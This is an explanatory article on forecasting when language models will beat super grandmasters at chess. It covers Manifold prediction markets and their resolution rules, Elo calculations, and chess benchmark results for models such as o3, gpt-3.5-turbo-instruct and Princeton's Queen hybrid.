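# Forecasting when language models will master games, cryptic puzzles and constructed languages

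## What these forecasts are about and how to read them

On Manifold, a website where people trade shares in the answers to questions, more than 2,000 traders have bet on whether a large language model will beat a "super grandmaster" at chess by the end of 2028. A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a neural network that learns mainly by predicting text and that people then use for many tasks. A super grandmaster is, informally, a grandmaster with a rating of 2700 or more in classical (slow) chess. Only 44 active players had such a rating in July 2015. Kommersant's *Чемпион по провалам* (2026) calls 2700 the line between ordinary grandmasters and exceptionally strong ones. In July 2026, Gukesh Dommaraju, the reigning world champion, was one loss away from dropping below it.

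A trader who buys YES in Manifold's *Will a large language model beat a super grandmaster playing chess* is betting that a model will become good enough to win, that a super grandmaster will agree to play it, and that the game will satisfy the rules written by the market's creator, a user called MP. MP said the aim was to find out whether a general intelligence not built for chess can play it.

Forecasters also predict and bet on when a language model will reach similar milestones, such as solving cryptic crosswords, finishing a puzzle hunt (a team contest of linked puzzles without instructions) or translating a language it has hardly seen.

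### Why games, puzzles and translation

People already have ways to measure skill at these tasks. Chess players have ratings and titles, puzzle teams have finishing places, and a fluent speaker can tell a good translation from a bad one. Success is also easy to check in most cases. Checkmate decides a chess game, and a correct crossword answer fits both its clue and its squares. Translation is harder to check because two good translations of one sentence can differ, so somebody has to grade them.

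Google made much the same case for games in August 2025, when it launched Kaggle Game Arena, a platform on which models play each other. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* notes that games have clear results and get harder as the opponent gets stronger. It also calls play a robust signal of general problem-solving intelligence. That claim is harder to accept, because Google concedes that Stockfish, a specialised chess engine, would undoubtedly beat every leading language model. Nobody thinks Stockfish is generally intelligent, so what a win shows depends on the kind of system that won.

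Researchers turn to games because ordinary benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) have two problems. One is contamination, the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. A model that has read last year's crossword and its solution may recall the answer. It can also play a chess opening from memory, but most games soon reach positions that no one has recorded. The other problem is saturation, when the best scores are so close to the maximum that the benchmark no longer separates strong models from stronger ones. One trader in the Manifold market guessed that models would saturate a set of chess puzzles from the research group Epoch AI in late 2027. He thought saturation would correspond to the level of a good club player. He reported that Claude Opus 4.6 estimated a rating of 2200 to 2400 and Grok 4.1 estimated 2400 to 2800. A perfect score would show that the puzzles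 had become too easy, but it would not establish the model's rating.

Games still need a harness, the software around the model in a test. The harness determines what the model sees (a list of moves, a diagram, perhaps a list of legal moves), which tools it has, and what happens after an illegal move. Google published the harnesses of Game Arena as open source for this reason. The harness may have a large effect on a score. Another trader on Manifold noticed that one leaderboard rated general models at about 1800, while he put the play in Kaggle's 2025 tournament at about 500, and he suspected that a more favourable harness explained the higher figure. Anyone who compares two ratings for a language model has to rule out a difference in harness first.

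### Programs for one game, and models for none in particular

IBM engineer Alex Bernstein wrote the first complete chess program in 1957, according to the company's *Deep Blue*. Mac Hack VI beat the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus in 1967, according to the chronology in El Periódico's *Magnus Carlsen reúne tres de las cuatro coronas mundiales de ajedrez* (2026), but David Levy still won a match against the program Chess 4.7 by 4½–1½ in 1978. A later machine, Deep Thought, was the first to defeat a grandmaster. IBM hired two of its developers, and their next machine, Deep Blue, lost to the world champion Garry Kasparov by 4–2 in February 1996 and won the rematch by 3½–2½ in May 1997. A comparable win in Go came almost two decades later, in March 2016, when AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the great players of his generation, by four games to one. Demis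 Hassabis, who ran DeepMind, wrote in *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016) that the win came "a decade earlier than many predicted". He had a stake in the result and named no particular forecast, so the remark is weak evidence about forecasters, though it does show that people already disagreed about when such milestones would come.

Engineers built both machines for a single game. Deep Blue evaluated 200 million positions per second on 32 processors. Before the rematch, IBM improved its endgame databases and its function for judging positions, and hired more grandmasters to advise the team. None of that would have helped it play Go or translate a letter. AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero learned chess and the Japanese game shogi as well as Go, but it too could only play games.

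Any chess skill a general language model has is a by-product of training on text that includes game records and chess books. That skill was little use against a top player in July 2025, when Magnus Carlsen, bored on a journey, beat ChatGPT without losing a piece, while ChatGPT lost all its pawns. According to El Periódico, ChatGPT then estimated his strength at 1800 to 2000, well below his actual rating of 2839.

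Queen, a chess-playing language model with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), illustrates the difference between the two kinds of system. Adithya Bhaskar, Jeffrey Cheng and Danqi Chen of Princeton released it in October 2026. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo Once Its Chess Engine* (2026) reports a rating of 2697 for it, three points short of the super grandmaster line. But Queen contains a network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine. That network processes the board position, and a small off-the-shelf language model reads its output and writes a move with reasons. The engine network alone is rated 2987, while the language model without it is rated 514 and lost all 32 of its games. Almost all of Queen's chess ability therefore comes from the engine. If such a system beat a grandmaster, it would be another engine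 victory like Deep Blue's over Garry Kasparov in 1997, but with better commentary on the moves.

Months earlier, a trader on Manifold had asked about nearly the same case, whether a language model would count if someone encoded a chess program in its layers. Another trader replied that such a model would hardly count as a system that wasn't created for chess.

### What a model does when it reasons in text

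A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word. The network takes in all the text so far and computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text, and runs the network again.

Suppose the text is a game record that begins 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3. A model that answers directly will probably continue with Nc6, as it would finish a familiar proverb. A reasoning model first writes out candidate moves, the opponent's likely replies and a verdict on each line, sometimes retracting what it wrote earlier. Every token it writes becomes input for the tokens after it, so the model can build on its earlier steps and use far more computation on one move than a direct answer would allow.

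This resembles the search that Deep Blue carried out in hardware, but it is slower. Unless the harness supplies the current position at each turn, the model has to work out where every piece stands from the written moves, and one mistake can lead to an illegal move or a lost queen. The super grandmaster market allows written reasoning of any length but doesn't allow the model to use a chess engine.

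### Reading a price, a community prediction and a median date

In a prediction market, people trade shares that pay out if an event happens. On Manifold, a YES share pays one unit of mana (Ṁ), the site's play money, if the answer is yes, and nothing otherwise. YES in the super grandmaster market stood at 42% in June 2026, according to Accrue's *Manifold Creator*, so a share cost about Ṁ0.42. A trader who thinks the chance is 60% expects to gain Ṁ0.18 per share and buys YES, which pushes the price up, while a trader who thinks it is 30% buys NO for Ṁ0.58, which pushes the price of YES down.

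One participant left a standing order for Ṁ25,000 of NO at 55%. At that price a NO share costs Ṁ0.45, so the order makes sense only for someone who thinks a model has less than a 55% chance of winning. Many such orders together set the market price, and people who stake more mana move it further. Readers can treat the price as a rough probability, even if no single trader holds exactly that belief. Accrue lists the amount traded as $1.9M, but Manifold's own page lists it as Ṁ1.9m, and mana has no cash value.

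Metaculus users enter their forecasts directly instead of trading, and the site combines them into a community prediction. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether the 2024 world chess champion would be decided in the first ten games, the result is a probability. For other questions, the result is a quantity, which can be mistaken for a probability when it is given as a percentage. For example, several dozen forecasters estimated that the best score on part of VideoGameBench, a test of models on video games, would be 42.6% at the start of 2028. That figure is the score they expect, not the probability of an event.

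When the quantity is a date, forecasters usually report a median and two quartiles. In a hypothetical forecast with a lower quartile of 2028, a median of 2031 and an upper quartile of 2040, the forecaster gives a 25% chance that the milestone comes by 2028, 50% by 2031 and 75% by 2040. The remaining 25% covers every later date, and "never" if the question allows it. The gap after the median is often wider than the gap before it, because a delay has no natural limit.

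Survey quartiles are easy to misread because they sometimes describe the spread between the respondents' median dates. That spread measures disagreement, and it can be narrow even when every respondent is very unsure.

A market with a fixed deadline gives only one point on such a curve. A price of 42% for the end of 2028 implies a median date later than 2028 but doesn't show how much later.

### The Elo scale

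The Elo rating is a number for playing strength, and its meaning lies in the differences between players. From the ratings of two players one computes the expected score of either, that is, the chance of winning plus half the chance of drawing:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent − player)/400))

With equal ratings, the exponent is 0, the power of ten is 1, and the expected score is 1/2. For a player rated 200 points above the opponent, the exponent is −0.5, the power of ten is about 0.316, and the expected score is 1/1.316, or 0.76. At 400 points, the exponent is −1 and the expected score is 1/1.1, or 0.91. The weaker player's expected score is 1 minus the stronger player's. The Irish Chess Union's *Basic Rating Formulae* gives the same formula. The international federation, FIDE (2023), instead prescribes a table in its rating regulations. An older FIDE handbook page, *Some comments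 on the Rating system*, describes the table as closely matching the formula.

| Rating gap | Stronger player, formula | Weaker player, formula | Stronger player, FIDE table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.92 |

Real games come close to this. ChessBase's *The Elo rating system* found that favourites scored 88.2% in 836 games with a gap of exactly 400 points. The outsiders took nearly 12% of the points, compared with the 9% the formula predicts. That difference is small for most purposes but noticeable to anyone betting on an upset.

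An expected score counts a draw as half a win, so it can be higher than the chance of winning. A model rated 2500 would have an expected score of 0.24 against a grandmaster rated 2700. That might mean 24% wins and no draws, or 8% wins and 32% draws. Even in the second case, the model would have a chance of 1 − 0.92^10, about 57%, of winning at least one of ten independent games. A model can therefore reach a milestone that requires a single win well before it is as strong as its opponent, provided that someone of that class keeps playing it.

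Ratings are also comparable only within the pool of players who produced them. FIDE does not rate a match in which one player is unrated, so an exhibition match against a grandmaster would not give a language model a FIDE rating. Models' ratings come from other pools, whose baselines are arbitrary. One Manifold trader ran a tournament between versions of two small chess-playing networks and got ratings from 1240 to 1780. He warned that the whole list might need shifting because he had just picked 1500 as the baseline.

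ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) reports an Elo score of 1527 for Gemini 4 Carbon, the top model in the general ranking on the website Arena in late November 2026. Arena computes this score from blind votes by users who compare chatbots' answers, so it doesn't measure skill at chess.

### The parts of a forecast

A forecast about a milestone has four parts. The wording defines which events count. Measurement establishes how good models are now, on a scale that extends to the milestone. Prediction uses a market, a survey or a trend line to estimate when models will get from that level to the milestone. Inference draws a conclusion about models' general ability from their reaching the milestone. MP was interested in this last step when he set up his market.

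The wording comes first because it determines what the other three are about. A smaller market with the same title, Manifold's *Will a large language model beat a super grandmaster playing chess*, stood at 55% in October 2025. Its creator deliberately made it a duplicate with different resolution criteria.

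## How the wording of a question decides what is forecast

MP opened the super grandmaster market on 13 February 2023. On 28 March he rewrote the description, saying that the market had grown fast on an unclear one. He promised not to bet in the market, offered a refund to anyone who felt betrayed by the new text, and warned that the market would still "require judgement". He clarified the rules six more times between January and December 2025. As of March 2026, Manifold's page presents these later clarifications as AI summaries of his comments, and at least one trader thought that a summary had misstated MP's position.

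The question's title used to give the deadline as "by 2028", which a reader could take to mean before 2028 begins, although Manifold lists 1 January 2029 as the closing date. The title now says "by EOY 2028" (end of year), so a win during 2028 counts as a yes.

### MP's rules one by one

The market's first description didn't define a language model. In March 2023 MP said that he would go by what the media and a program's makers call it, and that a program marketed as a chess engine would be unlikely to qualify. A trader objected that anyone could add slight chatbot functions to an engine and call the result a language model. MP answered that he would resolve the market YES if The Verge, a technology news site, reported on such a program as a language model. This exchange, on Manifold's page as of January 2025, led to the rule of 21 January 2025 that reputable media must recognise the program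 as a language model. The makers' own label isn't enough to make a winning engine count, but a winning hybrid counts if journalists call it a language model.

Relying on the press's terminology could also make the question resolve no despite a real success. Another trader feared that the press would find a new name for reasoning models, so that people would be betting on terminology. MP removed part of that risk on 11 September 2025, when he said that reasoning models qualify if they meet the other criteria. A third trader preferred the definition in a related question, which counted a model as a language model if it was in the top three of a public chatbot ranking. That definition would exclude almost any small model specialised for chess, without depending on what journalists call it.

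The rule about "blind" chess has caused the most confusion. On 14 June 2025 MP specified that the grandmaster and the model must tell each other their moves in standard notation, such as Nf3 for a knight moving to f3. Some traders concluded that only the model must play without a picture of the board. Others took "blind" in its usual chess sense, in which the grandmaster can't see a board either and must remember the position. On an older copy of Manifold's page, an answer to a question addressed to MP supports this stricter reading. The notation rule alone changes little, since people usually play language models that way. But if the grandmaster must also play blindfold, a model's win over a grandmaster who can see a board would not count.

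In July 2025, a trader on the same page estimated that the blindfold would lower the grandmaster's playing strength by about 200 rating points, from 2700 to 2500. A model of strength 2500 would then be an even match, so the blindfold makes it easier for the model to win if a game takes place. The trader thought this would move the market's odds by only a percentage point or two. A second trader replied that the blindfold matters mainly because it makes the game less likely to happen, and the first agreed. The question could also resolve no because, as Manifold's commenters pointed out, a grandmaster who streams the game and opens a board for the audience is technically no longer playing blind.

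The rules on outside help distinguish a model's own ability from what it can achieve with help. Since March 2023, MP has allowed the model to use only its weights (its parameters) and written reasoning, so any win with the help of a chess engine or a database of games counts as a no. On 13 September 2025, MP allowed a model to run parallel copies of itself, which can examine different moves or carry out a tree search (working through moves, the replies to them, and the replies to those). A win by many copies working together therefore counts as a yes. On 20 December 2025, he ruled out a model that writes its own chess engine, for example in Python, and lets the engine choose the moves. He wants to see chess skill as an emerging characteristic of the model itself.

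One trader had argued that a model with enough scratch space could work through the AlphaZero algorithm in text, step by step, without being any good at chess. MP's rules seem to permit this but forbid running the same algorithm as a Python script, so the distinction depends on where the computation happens rather than on the algorithm. The coding ban still has a large effect, because searching in text is very slow and a model that programs well but plays badly can't write a program to play for it.

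A rule against using a chess engine is also hard to enforce. A trader expected that by 2028 the large models would be so proprietary, and so closely tied to other software, that outsiders couldn't tell whether one was calling Stockfish.

MP set no time control, and on 6 September 2025 he confirmed that blitz, rapid, classical and casual online games all count. This favours yes, because a very long game gives the model's copies time to search and a very short one puts human reflexes at a disadvantage. But on an older copy of Manifold's page, a trader reported timing GPT-4o at 2.1 to 3.7 seconds per move with no written reasoning, so in a game with 15 seconds per player it would have run out of time on its sixth move. Another trader replied that a smaller, faster model could avoid this.

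MP excludes games "for fun" at his discretion. His example was Hikaru Nakamura losing to ChatGPT because he played the Bongcloud, a joke opening that brings the king out on the second move. Such a win would not count toward yes. An update on 6 September 2025 narrowed the exclusion, so that an unusual opening or quick, unpretentious play does not by itself make a game "for fun". The update also required the opponent to be a grandmaster with a classical rating of 2700 or higher. The original wording was "above 2,700", so a player rated exactly 2700 now qualifies.

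MP has not set a rule for illegal moves. When someone asked about them, a trader assumed the usual penalties would apply, which he described as lost time at first and a lost game at the third offence. Another asked whether software could restrict the model to legal moves. If a model plays well but occasionally loses track of a piece, the treatment of illegal moves could determine how the market resolves.

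### Bayesian's version

Bayesian, the user who created the duplicate market, did not want it to resolve no "on a technicality" when people would feel that a language model had really won. Under the rules on its Manifold page as of August 2025, the grandmaster may play blindfold, at a board or in any other format, as long as he is trying to win. The model must be able to do more than play chess, such as hold a conversation. It may keep notes and call other copies of itself, but may not receive an opening book or a formula for evaluating positions. Bayesian also leaned towards letting software block illegal moves, because he thought a model of superhuman strength would hardly need this help.

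Bayesian found it harder to decide whether models made of parts should count. One example is a mixture of experts, a network with many subnetworks, only some of which process any given token. On 21 June 2025 he said that such a model would probably count if its experts trained together and one of them happened to become good at chess. He thought a system of separately trained models probably wouldn't count if a router sent chess questions to a chess specialist. He also wanted every subnetwork to understand a human language such as English.

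A trader named Quillist challenged Bayesian by arguing that developers could deliberately specialise subnetworks for writing code, and almost everyone would still call the whole system a language model. Bayesian's answer relied on what people would accept as a language model winning, which is an honest basis for a bet but not a technical one. Quillist's analogy is a good argument against a ban on specialisation, but a weaker one against a ban on routers, because a router can attach any program to a chatbot, including one that has learned nothing from language.

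Bayesian added time limits to the rules because of the parallel copies. IsaacKing, another trader, warned that a model free to call itself without limit could explore the entire game tree. He conceded that nobody has the computing power for that and that even Stockfish cannot come close, but he still wanted a clock. He thought games of 10 to 60 minutes would test a model hardest, because it would benefit from perfect memory in longer games and from raw speed in shorter ones. Bayesian ruled on 23 July 2025 that a game must have time controls and that a correspondence game over many days won't count. On 11 August he set a minimum of 30 seconds. A win in a week-long game could therefore resolve MP's market YES without affecting Bayesian's.

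### mr_mino's market

A third creator, mr_mino, made himself the opponent instead of a grandmaster. His FIDE rating is about 1900. In Manifold's *Which of these Language Models will beat me at chess*, as it stood in April 2026, he plays each new model once, with the white pieces and at a rapid time control. Before each reply the model receives the moves so far in PGN, the usual format for game records, and the current position in FEN, a one-line code for where the pieces stand. This helps the model because it doesn't have to reconstruct the board from memory.

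mr_mino's published prompt tells the model that it can think as long as it likes, which fits poorly with a rapid time control, and forbids external tools and searches. The model loses if it uses a tool or makes three illegal moves, though he ignores slips of notation such as Nd2 for Nbd2. Meta's Muse Spark was the first model to lose through illegal moves, after it repeated a capture that he had told it was illegal. If he thinks the model's position is hopeless, about as bad as being a rook down with nothing in return, he shows it to a friend and counts the game as his win if the friend agrees. Claude Opus 4.7 lost that way after giving up a bishop on move 15. Adjudication removes the small chance that he would throw away a winning position, so it makes a "no" resolution slightly more likely.

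The options in this market are easy to misread. A draw resolves the option for a single model at 50%, but the option "any model announced before 2029" requires an outright win. The 2029 deadline applies to the model's announcement, so the winning game could take place after 2028.

The procedure is easy to repeat, and others can check it using the published moves, but it measures success against one man's chess. In all six games on the page he opened with the queen's pawn and developed his bishop to g2, so the games did not test how well a model plays against other openings. He also has a stake in the outcome, since several of his game reports appear beside purchases of NO, whereas MP has promised not to trade in his own market.

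### A chess network that can talk

Suppose someone attaches a chat function to a specialised chess network and the combination beats a super grandmaster. MP considered a similar case when a trader asked about fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a narrower set of data. He called it a grey area. He said he wouldn't be happy if somebody fine-tuned a model just to force a resolution, but he saw no sense in accepting chess training by a large laboratory and rejecting the same training by an outsider. His working test was whether the model could still talk about anything except chess, and if it couldn't, he would call it an engine. He would wait to decide about a model that could beat the grandmaster Fabiano Caruana but didn't know the capital of France until one arrived.

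Queen, the Princeton system that contains a network from the chess engine Leela, is a harder case because it also contains a language model. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) calls it a "chess-language model". Novaknown describes it as a chatbot with a chess engine inside it, and reports that the Leela network has 240 million parameters, the language model about 3 billion, and the layers that connect them some 470 million. The Leela network supplies nearly all of the chess ability but has only about 6% of Queen's parameters.

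MP's rule about labels gives no clear answer, because the makers and the press already use different words. His ban on outside help doesn't settle the case either, because the Leela network is part of Queen's own weights. Only his stated purpose, to test a general intelligence that nobody built for chess, strongly suggests that Queen shouldn't count. Bayesian's rules exclude Queen for two reasons, because its specialist chess network isn't a language model and can't process English. The question wouldn't come up under mr_mino's rules, because he plays only standard releases from major laboratories and excludes chess-specific models.

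| System that wins | MP | Bayesian | mr_mino |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen, or a similar hybrid | Probably no, at his discretion | No | He wouldn't play it |
| A chatbot that routes chess to a separately trained specialist | Open | Probably no | No in principle, but he might not notice the routing |
| A general chatbot that its maker trained heavily on chess | Probably yes, if it can still converse | Yes | Yes, if a major laboratory releases it |
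| A general chatbot that codes and runs its own engine | No | No | No, it forfeits the game |

A forecaster who expects a hybrid to succeed should give MP's market a higher probability than Bayesian's. Bayesian's format is looser, so a forecaster who expects success from a general chatbot should usually give Bayesian's market the higher probability.

### Skill, opportunity and ruling

Three things have to go right for a yes in MP's market. A model must become strong enough to win at least one of the games that super grandmasters would seriously play against it. A super grandmaster must then play it seriously under the rules. Finally, MP must accept the result. The probability of yes is the product of the three, as long as each factor is estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones have come true:

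P(yes) = P(strong enough) × P(serious game, if strong enough) × P(accepted, if it wins)

Suppose a forecaster assigns probabilities of 0.7 to skill, 0.5 to opportunity and 0.9 to the ruling. The product is about 0.32, so the forecaster should sell YES at the June 2026 price of 42%, even though they think a model will probably be good enough.

A reader can also work back from a market price to the chance that models become strong enough. If opportunity is 0.5 and the ruling is 0.9, a price of 42% implies a 93% chance (0.42 / 0.45). If opportunity is 0.9 and the ruling is 0.95, the same price implies only 49%. A reader cannot tell from the price alone which of these the traders believe.

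Other forecasts are worded more loosely. Khoja's *AI and Its Consequences* gives an 80% chance that "a general frontier language model" will beat a super grandmaster by the end of 2028. This forecast doesn't require the model to play blindfolded, but it still requires a game to take place. If the 80% were a belief about skill alone, applying the invented factors above would give 36% for MP's market. The gap between 80% and 42% may therefore reflect differences in wording as much as disagreement about chess. In mr_mino's market, the opportunity factor is close to 1 because he has committed to playing, so its prices are much closer to a belief about skill, though at a far lower level of play.

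### Would a grandmaster still play blindfold?

Several traders think opportunity is the weakest factor. One suggested in January 2025 that the main question was whether a super grandmaster would play a serious game against a language model. Another later argued that grandmasters play blindfold against models only because the models are bad. This trader said the games are amusing while the model makes random illegal moves, but grandmasters will want to see the board once it plays well. The trader therefore expected that even if models become better than super grandmasters, a model will probably never beat one in a public blindfold game.

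MP replied that Magnus Carlsen had already played ChatGPT under exactly the market's requirements, referring to their game of July 2025. *Magnus Carlsen, world’s number one chess player, defeats ChatGPT in chess match* (Ngo, 2025) reports that the game lasted 53 moves and that Carlsen posted the screenshots on 10 July. Carlsen told ChatGPT that it had played the opening well but had failed to follow it up. ChatGPT resigned "as agreed", according to Firstpost's *Magnus Carlsen forces ChatGPT to resign in chess game* (2025). ChessTV's *Magnus Carlsen vs ChatGPT* calls the game casual and identifies the opening as a Philidor Defence.

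The reply is useful evidence of how MP would rule. If this game met the requirements, he would accept a casual game in a chat window, and a win for ChatGPT would probably have resolved his market YES. The reply is less useful for estimating the opportunity factor, which is the chance that a super grandmaster will play a strong model. This game shows only that one will play a weak model, and as another trader answered, Carlsen played that way because losing was inconceivable.

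One argument for that chance came from a trader who doubted that a grandmaster would agree to such a game, but expected the developers of a strong model to want one because the result would be interesting. Kasparov agreed to a rematch with Deep Blue when it could already take points from him, but he could see the board. A sponsor who wanted a spectacle would have little reason to add a blindfold, except to meet MP's rules.

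If the sceptics are right, better models could lower the price. The illustrative 0.7 for skill could consist of a 0.3 chance that the best model of 2028 is barely strong enough and a 0.4 chance that it is far stronger than any human. If a suitable game happens with probability 0.7 in the first case and 0.35 in the second, the chance of getting both a strong enough model and a suitable game is 0.21 + 0.14 = 0.35. Multiplying by the 0.9 for MP's ruling gives the same 0.32 as before. If progress then speeds up and traders revise the two chances to 0.1 and 0.6, they still put the probability that models will be strong enough at 0.7, but the probability of yes falls to (0.07 + 0.21) × 0.9, or about 0.25. Most of this effect would disappear under Bayesian's rules, which allow the grandmaster to look at a board.

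## How well language models play chess

The 0.7 for skill in the last calculation was only an illustration, and measurements of real play don't directly provide a better figure. In 2026, four leaderboards rated the same model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 1149, 1511, 1869 and 2178. By the Elo formula, a player rated 2178 would score more than 99% against one rated 1149. Differences in how testers set up and score the games can cause gaps this large, because a model can fail at several points before the quality of its move matters.

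### From a line of text to a move

A model that plays from text usually receives the game in one of two notations. PGN records the moves:

`1. e4 e5 2. Nf3`

FEN describes the position that those moves lead to:

`rnbqkbnr/pppp1ppp/8/4p3/4P3/5N2/PPPP1PPP/RNBQKB1R b KQkq - 1 2`

The FEN string lists the board's eight ranks (rows) from Black's side to White's, separated by slashes. Capital letters stand for White's pieces, small letters for Black's, and digits give the number of consecutive empty squares. The rest means that it is Black's turn, both players may still castle on either side, no en passant capture is possible, one half-move has passed since the last capture or pawn move, and the game is on move 2.

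Given only a PGN move list, the model has to reconstruct the position. "Nf3" gives the knight's destination but not its starting square, so the model must work out which knight could get there. FEN gives the position directly but makes spatial relationships harder to track, because squares on the same file (column) are far apart in the string. To determine whether a rook on e1 attacks a queen on e8, the model has to count letters and digits in eight separate groups.

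Which board format works best depends on the model. In *LLM CHESS*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) ran o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, at low effort against an opponent that picks legal moves at random. The model scored 73.3% with the board drawn in chess symbols, 88.3% with a grid of letters, and 95.0% with FEN. xAI's Grok 3 Mini scored 61.7%, 63.3% and 63.3% respectively. Each setting had 30 games, so a ten-point gap may be luck, but the 22-point gap between o4-mini's worst and best formats probably isn't.

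The model then has to find a legal move. Kolasani and colleagues print an error message from a game in which Black has two rooks, two bishops and five pawns against a king and one pawn. The model, playing Black, tries to move a pawn from d5 to e4, but e4 is empty and pawns move diagonally only to capture. The move would have been legal if a white piece had stood there, so this looks like a mistake about the board rather than the rules.

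Finally, the model has to look far enough ahead to avoid blunders. Kolasani and colleagues count a move as a blunder if it lowers the player's winning chances by at least 30 percentage points, using a formula from the chess site Lichess that converts Stockfish's evaluation of a position into a percentage. In an even position, giving away a rook lowers those chances by about 36 points and is a blunder, while giving away a knight lowers them by about 25 and counts only as a "mistake". GPT-4.1-mini, which doesn't reason before it answers, blundered on 31.3% of its moves, and o4-mini at medium effort on 4.2%. Even at the lower rate, a player has an 82% chance of blundering at least once in 40 moves, if blunders are independent.

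These weaknesses show less in the opening, where a model can follow games in its training data. The Spectator found that the models' openings often made sense but called their overall play "woeful". Almost all the games began with the Sicilian Defence, presumably because people write about it so much.

### The surprise of 2023

In September 2023 OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a model designed to continue text rather than to chat. Users soon noticed that it played sensible chess when they gave it the first lines of a PGN file to continue. In *Debunking the Chessboard* (2023), the computer scientist Mathieu Acher tested it against Stockfish at reduced strengths. He estimated its rating at about 1750, a solid club level, although it produced an illegal move in 16% of the games. OpenAI's chat models, including the larger GPT-4, played much worse.

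A public leaderboard that estimates ratings on the Lichess scale listed gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct at 1643 in late November 2026, the highest rating of any model that doesn't reason before moving. GPT-4 was rated 6, and a bot that moves at random was rated 400. The random bot can outrank GPT-4 because its moves are always legal, while only 87% of GPT-4's first attempts were legal.

The model played illegal moves in one game out of six, which a chess engine would hardly do. This makes it difficult to believe, as some people suspected, that OpenAI was passing the moves to a hidden engine.

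Training data is a better explanation, though only a partial one. OpenAI researchers disclosed in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) that GPT-4's training data included chess games in PGN, all by players rated 1800 or higher. A model trained to predict the next move in such games will tend to play like a club player, but GPT-4 still played badly as a chatbot.

The remaining possible explanation is the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. It might erase the chess skill, or only make it hard to use because a conversation looks nothing like a game record. The blogger Dynomight tested this in 2024 by asking GPT-4o to repeat the whole game so far before giving its next move. Its play improved a great deal, which suggests that at least part of the skill had survived. OpenAI hasn't published enough about the training of either model to settle the question.

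Kolasani and colleagues object that reports of surprisingly good chess often depend on a few models, on completing a static game record or on idealised prompts. This is a good reason not to treat 1750 as a general rating for the model. But the prompt alone doesn't explain the result, since the same kind of prompt had failed with other models.

### What the architecture can learn

Language models are transformers, a type of neural network that processes sequences of tokens. In 2024 Anian Ruoss, Grégoire Delétang and colleagues at DeepMind showed how well a transformer can play if it learns only chess. They took 10 million games from Lichess and used Stockfish to estimate the winning chances of every legal move in every position, producing about 15 billion training examples. Their largest network had 270 million parameters, far fewer than a modern chatbot has.

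To choose a move, the software gives the network the FEN string with each legal move in turn. The network estimates the winning chances after each move, and the software plays the move with the highest estimate, without examining the opponent's replies. The network still reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess. That is far beyond club level, though it isn't a FIDE rating.

The result is strong evidence that transformers can play chess well, but weaker evidence about chatbots. Stockfish had searched ahead to produce every training example, so the network learned a compressed form of that search, whereas a chatbot trained on game records and chess books does not. The software also supplied the position and the legal moves, two things that chatbots get wrong. Against other bots on Lichess, the same network was rated only about 2300, almost 600 points below its other rating on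 the site, so all the ratings that follow should be read with caution.

### The measurements of 2025

Kaggle's exhibition tournament of August 2025 matched eight general models in a knockout. Each match had up to four games, and the first model to reach 2.5 points advanced, according to Take Take Take's *Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Tournament*. A model lost the game if it failed four times in a row to produce a legal move. BBC's *OpenAI beats Elon Musk's Grok in AI chess tournament* reports that OpenAI's o3 won without losing a game and beat xAI's Grok 4 in the final, where Grok repeatedly lost its queen. Grok had looked like the strongest player until the semi-finals. Four games are too few to rank two models, so Kaggle also played many more matches behind the scenes.

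Those matches produced the first rating list, and Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published* gives o3 an estimated human rating of 1686 and Grok 4 1395. The models played from text alone, without tools, in more than 40 matches per pairing, although Google had announced more than a hundred. Magnus Carlsen, commenting on the final, put o3 at roughly 1200 and Grok at 800. Both estimates could be fair, since Carlsen was judging the moves he saw in one match and Kaggle was fitting ratings to the results of hundreds.

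LLM Chess, Kolasani and colleagues' benchmark, put o3 lower still, at 758. Each move is a short conversation in which the model can request the current board or the list of legal moves, or make a move. It doesn't see the earlier moves of the game. The model loses if it gives three invalid replies in a row or takes ten turns without moving, and the game is a draw after 100 moves.

In the first phase, each model played Black in 30 games against an opponent that moved at random. A human beginner easily beats such an opponent. Models without reasoning won 0.7% of their games on average and lost 71.9% because they failed to follow the instructions. GPT-4o rarely broke the rules but drew 90% of its games because it couldn't force checkmate before the move limit. Reasoning models won 45.4% on average, and o3 at medium effort won every game.

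The better models then faced Dragon 1, a chess engine with adjustable strength. Its lowest level corresponds to a rating of about 250 on Chess.com, and each further level adds about 125. Kolasani and colleagues looked for the rating R at which the Elo formula predicts exactly the total score that the model achieved:

sum of actual scores = sum of 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent − R)/400))

The ratings include an extra 35 points because the models always played black. With this adjustment, o3 at low effort had a rating of 758, compared with 611 for the average Chess.com user.

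The individual results don't fit o3's overall rating of 758 well. Against level 5, rated 750, o3 scored 71.9%, which implies a rating of about 950. Against level 10, rated 1375, it scored 3.0%, which implies about 805. The overall rating can only be lower than both if o3 did worse against the weakest levels than a player of its strength should. Timeouts may be one reason, because the benchmark counts them as losses against Dragon even if the model is winning. The 758 rating therefore probably reflects o3's reliability in this harness as well as its chess skill.

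Kolasani and colleagues also tried running several copies of a model together, which MP's market rules allow. Three copies of o4-mini at low effort proposed moves and a fourth, at medium effort, chose among them. This did slightly better than one copy at medium effort, but using five proposers did slightly worse. More reasoning by a single copy helped more reliably. The experiment was small and involved no tree search, so it doesn't rule out gains from organising the copies better.

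In a third test, *ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026), 13 models played more than 800 games. None beat Maia-1100, a network that imitates the moves of amateur players rated about 1100 on Lichess, and some lost to an opponent that chose moves at random. The conference paper appeared in July 2026, but the first version (*ChessArena*, 2025) dates from September 2025, so the results describe an older generation of models. Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on chess, and it played nearly as well as much larger reasoning models. Training with fairly little compute can therefore make a general model much better at chess.

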